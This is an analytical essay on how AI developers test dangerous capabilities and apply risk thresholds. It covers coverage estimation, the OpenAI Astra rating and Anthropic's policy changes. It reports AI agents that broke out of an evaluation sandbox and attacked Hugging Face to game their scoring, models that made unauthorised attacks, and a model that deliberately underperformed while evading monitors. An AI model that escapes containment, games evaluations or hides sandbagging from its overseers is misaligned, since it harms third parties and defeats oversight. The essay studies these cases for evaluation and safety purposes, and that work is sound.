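A risk estimate includes only the scenarios that analysts have thought of. If they estimate the losses from ransomware and phishing but overlook attacks on water companies, the total will be too low, however carefully they work. Coverage is the share of harmful scenarios in a hazard class that the tests examine. Developers can rarely calculate it because nobody has a complete list of those scenarios.

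### Four kinds of coverage

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers. The developer may overlook an attack through one of the hospital's suppliers, which is a gap in scenarios. It may test how well the model finds software flaws but not how well it deceives staff, which is a gap in abilities. It may run every test in English, with short tasks and a single copy of the model, which leaves gaps in the conditions of use. The model could also cause a harm outside all of the developer's hazard classes.

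| Kind of coverage | Evidence that would support a claim of good coverage | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios within a class | Separate teams list scenarios and find few that the others missed, and new incidents fit the list | The teams may share the same assumptions |
| Abilities a scenario needs | Every step of the scenario has a matching test, and specialists know of no way around a step | Attackers may invent a route that skips a step |
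| Conditions of use | Results stay similar across languages, tools, task lengths and numbers of agents | There are too many combinations to test them all |
| Hazards outside every class | A continuing search, with a record of what it looked at and how often it found something new | A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places |

Counting scenarios can be misleading. Tests that cover nine out of ten scenarios cover only half of the expected harm if the tenth scenario accounts for the other half. Coverage of abilities is usually the easiest to demonstrate, because a scenario has a limited number of steps.

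Testing a model under every combination of 10 scenarios, 20 languages, five sets of tools, four task lengths and three numbers of agents would take 12,000 tests. About 200 well-chosen tests could include every pair of conditions, such as each language with each set of tools, but they could still miss a failure that occurs only when three specific conditions are combined.

A test condition can have a large effect on the results. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could find known security flaws in real software. When the models had some context, each found between 71% and 100% of the flaws in JavaScript code, but only 16% to 62% of those in C. The programming language mattered more than the type of flaw, so a test that covered every type of flaw in only one language would have missed the more important difference.

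### Small changes to easy questions

Even changes to a question that look trivial can affect a result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names, word order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

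The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, answering all four versions correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. They failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions together produced only 11 failures. A tester who had used only one of those three would have seen few failures.

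Testers also can't rely on their own sense of what is easy. Models tended to get right the types of question that people most often got wrong, and did worst at visual tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed during development, so the 86% is not an estimate of everyday reliability. The models had no tools, and the questions didn't involve dangerous tasks. The study is good evidence that one version of a test question is too few, but it doesn't establish how many versions a test for a dangerous ability needs. For safeguards, consistency matters more than the single-try score because an attacker can reword a request that the model refuses.

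### Ways to find gaps

In structured hazard analysis, analysts trace pathways in a fixed order. They build a fault tree by working backwards from a harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or an event tree by working forwards from one failure. The branches still come from the analysts' knowledge, and Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse to be immature.

Open-ended red-teaming relies less on a prepared list, because testers try to make the model do something harmful and follow whatever looks promising. This can uncover a hazard that nobody suspected, unless the testers measure their success against existing categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a "coverage score" that counts how many of six threat categories an automated attacker has triggered. Triggering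 all six would provide no evidence about a seventh, though the paper also measures novelty by comparing each finding with known attacks.

Incident records can reveal gaps in testing, since an incident that fits none of a developer's scenarios is direct evidence of a condition the testers did not consider. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log cases of AI agents misbehaving and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. It had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Incident records are least useful for catastrophes that have never happened.

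Outside reviewers may bring different assumptions, and the overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 ways to cause a harm and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all the ways that exist, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain unfound. This estimate will be too low if both teams mostly find the obvious ways.

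### The Good–Turing estimate

A single team can make a similar estimate from how often its own findings repeat, using a method called the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma code. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where kinds of failure can take the place of species.

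If a team has made n findings, and f₁ of them are of a kind it has seen only once, then:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If 60 of 400 independent findings are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about 60 ÷ 400, or 15%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 400 findings at random. There is a 15% chance that none of the other 399 is of the same kind, in which case the removed finding would have been new to a team that had seen only the others. The next finding is in almost the same position. At this rate, the team should expect a new kind of failure about once in every seven findings, which is a good reason to keep testing.

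The estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical limit on its error, which for 400 findings is about 26 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 41%. The limit holds however common or rare each kind of failure is, so the actual error will usually be smaller. Guaranteeing an error of no more than five points would take about 10,000 findings.

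The result also depends on what the team counts as a new kind. If it groups failures by type of harm and then also separates them by language, the number of kinds seen only once might rise from 60 to 150, and the estimate from 15% to 38%, even though the findings are the same. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found a strong effect of this sort in data from wearable movement sensors. When the data were divided finely enough to reflect everyday use, about 95% of that use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A developer that publishes a Good–Turing estimate should therefore publish its categories too.

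The danger can also be serious when the estimate is low, because the estimate measures how often new kinds of failure occur, not how much harm they do. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each category by its consequences, but nobody can do this reliably for a failure they haven't imagined.

#### When testers do not resemble users

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the chance of a new discovery as a measure of the risk that remains after testing. This estimate works only if the findings are independent and come from the same mix of situations as future use. Otherwise, it describes only what the testers would find if they kept testing in the same way.

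Suppose a team tests only short conversations and records 400 failures, four of which are of a kind it saw only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 4/400, or 1%. Testing looks nearly complete, but the estimate covers only short conversations. If 30% of failures in real use occur during long tasks with tools, which the team never tested, and all of these are new to the team, the chance that the next failure in real use is new is (0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 100%), or about 31%.

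Testers' habits can also distort the estimate. If a team confirms every discovery with a second, slightly different example and counts both, no kind of failure will appear only once, so the estimate will be zero regardless of how much the team has missed.

Attackers make the problem worse because they search for whatever still works. Once a developer has fixed every known kind of failure, any successful attack must use an unknown kind or get past a fix. The developer can test for ordinary use by sampling randomly from records of real use, with suitable privacy protection, but it has no comparable sample of future attackers. The Good–Turing estimate therefore suits accidental failures better than deliberate misuse, and a low figure is much weaker evidence than a high one.

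### What companies promise about unknown risks

Few companies have publicly committed to search for hazards outside their own lists. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve company policies for a pre-release process specifically for identifying unknown risks, which could be new kinds of hazard or new routes to harm within a known class. For a full score, a company also had to detail the testers' time, resources, access and expertise, and explain why these were adequate. An internal process counted for 70% of the score and an external one for 30%.

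Nine of the twelve companies scored zero, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%. Amazon and G42 had indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA had indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding them.

Some companies did better at looking for new risks after release. Meta scored 63% because it described regular exercises for finding new threats and a way to add them to its risk assessment. G42 and Cohere each scored 25%, and the rest scored 10% or less. However, Meta set a high threshold for adding new risks, since the process began only when a model could enable a threat scenario from start to finish.

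A company that scored zero may still search for new categories of risk. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, which Stelling and colleagues did not count in their scores. Companies can also commit in writing to searching, as OpenAI once did. An early version of its framework set up a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk and described its existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues scored had no such programme.

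### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

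OpenAI meant each AI agent to work alone, without internet access. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, to get credit for tasks they couldn't solve. They were mistaken about the scoring, and many already had answers that the scorer would have accepted.

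OpenAI's most important failed assumption was that the test environment would contain the models. It had checked the environment beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had also assumed that it could run internal tests without all the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test.

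OpenAI was already using automated monitoring of models' written reasoning for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

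The break-in fell within hazard classes that OpenAI had already identified. Cyberattack was one of its main categories, and it was researching parts of loss of control. But the company had not prepared for conditions in which large numbers of agents cooperated for days on tasks they could not complete. The harm also arose during an evaluation, before any release.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Developers therefore need to account for the harm a model could cause during testing.

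The investigation also shows the limits of outside review. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so many that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where the report noted it, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The researchers had planned to stay for only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete data because they had pointed out gaps.

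### Whether partial coverage is enough

The developer of a general-purpose model can report what it tested, but it may be impossible to show that the tests cover a hazard class adequately. Nobody can list all the model's uses, so nobody knows what fraction of them the tests cover. New tools and new attackers keep adding possibilities, and every method of finding gaps depends on what somebody already knows or on a sample that may not resemble the future.

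The opposing view is that a developer doesn't need complete coverage if it can catch failures while they are still small. Broad classes help because one safeguard can work against many scenarios. Limits on a model's internet access, for example, may block an attack even if nobody predicted it. The developer can then release the model in stages and monitor what happens. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned this for its Astra model, giving only a handful of partners its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

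Suppose a harmful failure occurs once in 100,000 uses and the tests have missed it. A limited release with 300,000 uses would produce it three times on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one occurrence. A full release with a billion uses would produce it about 10,000 times. If somebody notices an early failure and the developer can correct the problem before the full release, the limited release prevents most of the harm.

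Learning from a limited release depends on early users resembling later ones, which is doubtful for misuse. A company chooses trusted partners because they are unlikely to attack anyone, so it learns little from them about what criminals will try. The first failure must also be small enough to survive and learn from, which is realistic for many frauds and cyberattacks but not for an engineered epidemic. A developer also can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

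Sceptics are right that nobody can prove that tests cover a whole hazard class, but this is a reason to restrict some releases more than others rather than reject all testing. Partial coverage is tolerable when harm starts small, someone can detect it quickly and the developer can withdraw access. If any of these conditions is missing, the developer needs stronger evidence before release, or safeguards that would work even if its list of scenarios were wrong.

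This approach works only if monitoring begins before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring whenever models at or above a certain level of ability use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. This adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run those models. Staff also have to act on what they see. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They allowed the tests to resume, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

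## Threshold decisions on real models

By December 2026, OpenAI had released models that it treated as having crossed a serious capability threshold for cyberattack, and Anthropic had done the same for biological weapons. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy, partly because it found its own thresholds too ambiguous. These decisions show how companies apply thresholds to models they want to sell.

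### How OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It announced this the next day. The Critical level is for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help, and it requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

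OpenAI acted on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay. According to Axios, this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

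According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August that its framework needed rewriting, both because of Astra's possible Critical rating and because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Its test results included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The score is weaker evidence than it looks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test covers 41 flaws and gives full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, a model that succeeded on only 60% of them would have about a two in three chance of a perfect score.

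OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned some of the answers in training, because the flaws were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw being tested, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory cannot explain this result, so it is better evidence of the model's ability than the perfect score.

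The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system and asked it to find a way to break into each. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked the model to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

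OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems, and these successes involved only two, so the company still had to judge how far they would carry over to others. The security company Irregular also tested Astra before release, with more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that criminals could do meaningful harm with the model, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

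Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, but seven failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 35%. OpenAI's specialists also let the model run up to 64 helper agents for many hours, and a difference in effort may explain part of the gap. Irregular's difficulty grades are predictions, and they were a poor guide to how models performed. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones. Even so, Irregular's results alone would not have shown that Astra met the definition. Given the doubt, OpenAI made the more cautious decision, which is easier to defend than the reverse.

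### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical and 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical. How much of the delay came from the threshold is unclear, because the company had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

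OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities because of the Critical rating but still released the model widely, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On OpenAI's tasks that required a working demonstration that a flaw was exploitable, the ordinary version completed 2.4% and the Daybreak Blue version 92%.

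Ordinary users therefore depend on safeguards that hold back an ability the model still has. OpenAI tested its refusals with requests designed to get past them, and Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each result were independent, someone who tried ten such requests would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The test left out the other protections, including separate programs that check for dangerous content and a system that suspends suspicious accounts. Four private testing firms examined the combined safeguards, and none found a way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness.

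OpenAI also added monitoring for actions Astra takes without its user's authorisation. The monitor can pause a task, but it runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the conversation.

OpenAI's leaders made the final judgement that all this was enough, on the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Both relied on an internal report on the safeguards, of which only a summary is public.

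### What outsiders found after the release

On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, meaning software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be right. OpenAI had used its own result as part of the case for release, but the institute's finding suggests that Astra's better behaviour does not extend to every setting.

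The institute published its main test of Astra's abilities on 1 December, almost three months after the release. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had security specialists review the design, and left no deliberate way in. The aim, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could find and use a route by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version from November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The original Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

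The institute says these results support the Critical rating for both versions. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only on this network under these conditions. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A real company's security team might notice an intruder in that time, but many small companies have no such team. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

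The outside evidence therefore mostly confirms that OpenAI was right to apply its highest rating. It is much less useful for judging whether the safeguards were good enough to justify the release, because the institute removed them for its test.

### Anthropic's precaution on biological weapons

Anthropic's first important threshold decision came more than a year earlier and was based on much less direct evidence. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied each capability threshold to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. At the time, all the company's models had the ordinary protections, ASL-2. To keep a more capable model at that level, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the next threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

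In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. The new protections included programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and better security against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic had these protections ready, so it went ahead with the release.

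Anthropic reported in February 2026 that tests had not settled how much biological risk its models posed. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too far from real laboratory work to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity".

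It has also revised the thresholds themselves. The table shows how they changed.

| Date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes that have expert teams |
| February 2026 | Significantly helps such people with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Helps expert-backed teams make novel weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
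| July 2026 | Much the same | Can stand in for a leading specialist in work on novel weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19 |

In February, Anthropic made the higher threshold harder to reach in one respect, by requiring damage far worse than that of a pandemic that killed millions. By July it had lowered the required damage to about the level of that pandemic. Outsiders who want to know whether Anthropic's models are getting closer to the threshold therefore have to account for changes in both the models and the threshold.

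The lower threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as requiring ASL-3 protections for essentially all of Anthropic's future models. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold. Only the higher threshold still has to be decided for each new model.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that month, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because a judgement that a model lacks an ability depends heavily on how well testers elicit it.

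OpenAI's biology results for Astra show that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how its refusals are scored. The company rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, because it scored above the alert thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. On one of the three, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, and refused to answer many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid mistaking good behaviour for ignorance, and this raised the score to 90%.

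To test for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used one existing test and three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. But OpenAI found the thresholds difficult to choose, and set them provisionally after internal discussion and, for most of the tests, a survey of 14 experts. One of the older tests it retired had a more basic flaw: a label in the software revealed that each question had exactly one right answer, which the models were not supposed to know.

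Low scores also call for caution because a model may underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, the company's monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This shows that Astra can hide poor performance when instructed, but does not show that it did so in the biology tests.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

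In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made the 2025 decision. In the old policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The new policy drops that language and no longer defines ascending safety levels.

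It instead separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. Under the old policy, it expected the next level to include protecting models from theft by the most capable states, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. In the report, it describes what the models can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then argues for an overall level of risk.

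Anthropic gives several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that crossing one would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous makes a weak case to others. Governments had also moved slowly. Finally, some safeguards it would eventually need may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

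The other main reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

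Competition explains the change better than ambiguity does. The old policy already handled ambiguous cases by assuming that the model had crossed the threshold, and this worked in May 2025. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the next set of protections is so expensive that a company making this assumption would fall behind its competitors. The company then needs either much better tests or a different rule, and Anthropic chose to change the rule.

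### Whether the change weakened Anthropic's commitments

Mowshowitz mainly objects that nothing in the new policy can block a release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument that a risk is under control, but only in some circumstances, and Anthropic decides whether the argument is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that its argument is strong. He also points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

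Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They became more positive as they looked closer. The old promise had an escape clause in case a less careful competitor caught up. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause, and they would rather it admit this than keep a promise it would break. None of the protections already in place became weaker.

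Their defence is persuasive about honesty but less so about safety. A promise that a company might break can still affect its behaviour, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Williams and Freund acknowledge this when they note that releasing an inadequately protected model would have drawn heavy scrutiny under the old policy, and that a company will now draw less if it reports high risk and defends the release. They also find a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, because if the problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds every company.

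The change also removed an intermediate threshold for automated research. When a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The February policy kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between current models' abilities and that point, because there might be little time left to respond once a model reached the higher one.

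### What METR made of the risk reports

Anthropic had tried the new format before adopting it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one from METR.

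By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a series of linked claims instead of a test with a pass mark. The report argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that serious, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and access controls would probably limit the harm if the models were misaligned. An outsider can agree with the rating while rejecting some of the claims.

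Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk from misalignment was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training had made them trustworthy or that its safeguards would stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

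This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. Limited capability is the one reason for low risk that Anthropic's own progress is certain to erode, and if the methods cannot detect higher risk, nobody will know when that reason no longer holds. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

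Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report, without wider access to the company, and describe the review as fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before the review came out.

METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for its second review, published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR's disagreement about the threshold, despite their agreement about the risk, supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous. It also shows why critics want someone other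 than the developer to apply them.

The reports do contain information that a pass or fail result would not. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems covered in the August report, including an instance in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Under the old system, Anthropic could have correctly stated a model's safety level without mentioning any such episode.

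### Whether a threshold has stopped a release

The table brings the decisions together.

| Decision | What it rested on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold | Release with stronger protections |
| Astra, cyberattack, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Pause in some internal work and a later release |
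| Anthropic's models, misalignment, August 2026 | A written argument that the risk was low | Continued use |
| Astra, cyberattack, 1 September 2026 | Tests and expert assessments | Release two days later, with limits on the most dangerous abilities |
| Astra, biology, September 2026 | Precaution, after mixed test results | Release with the safeguards for the High level |
| Mythos 5.2, biology, November 2026 | A judgement that the model was below the higher threshold | No further requirements from that threshold |

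Of the four decisions to treat a model as dangerous, only the September rating for cyberattack rested mainly on measurement, partly because cyberattack is easier to test. If a model breaks into a real browser in a laboratory, testers know it can do so, and the test harms nobody. Testers cannot ask a volunteer to make a real biological weapon, so they must use harmless substitutes, and companies will probably keep making decisions about biological weapons as a precaution.

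Crossing a threshold did not keep any of the models off the market. It changed how soon customers could use them, which abilities customers got and how closely the company monitored customers. This is consistent with both companies' policies, which allow a release if the safeguards are good enough. But it means the decision depends on the quality of the safeguards rather than the model's ability, and the evidence on safeguards is weaker. Several groups checked that Astra could do what OpenAI feared. The assessment of whether its safeguards would hold against determined criminals relied mostly on tests that OpenAI ran or commissioned, and on the judgement of OpenAI's leaders.

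Precaution has also caused fairly little disruption so far. OpenAI already had safeguards for the High level in biology, and Anthropic could build its ASL-3 protections without giving up a product. Astra caused OpenAI more disruption, through delayed work and extra monitoring, but the company had new protections ready within weeks. A harder case would be a model that crosses a threshold when the required safeguards do not exist and a competitor is about to release something similar. Anthropic foresaw that situation and, by its own account, restructured its policy before reaching it.
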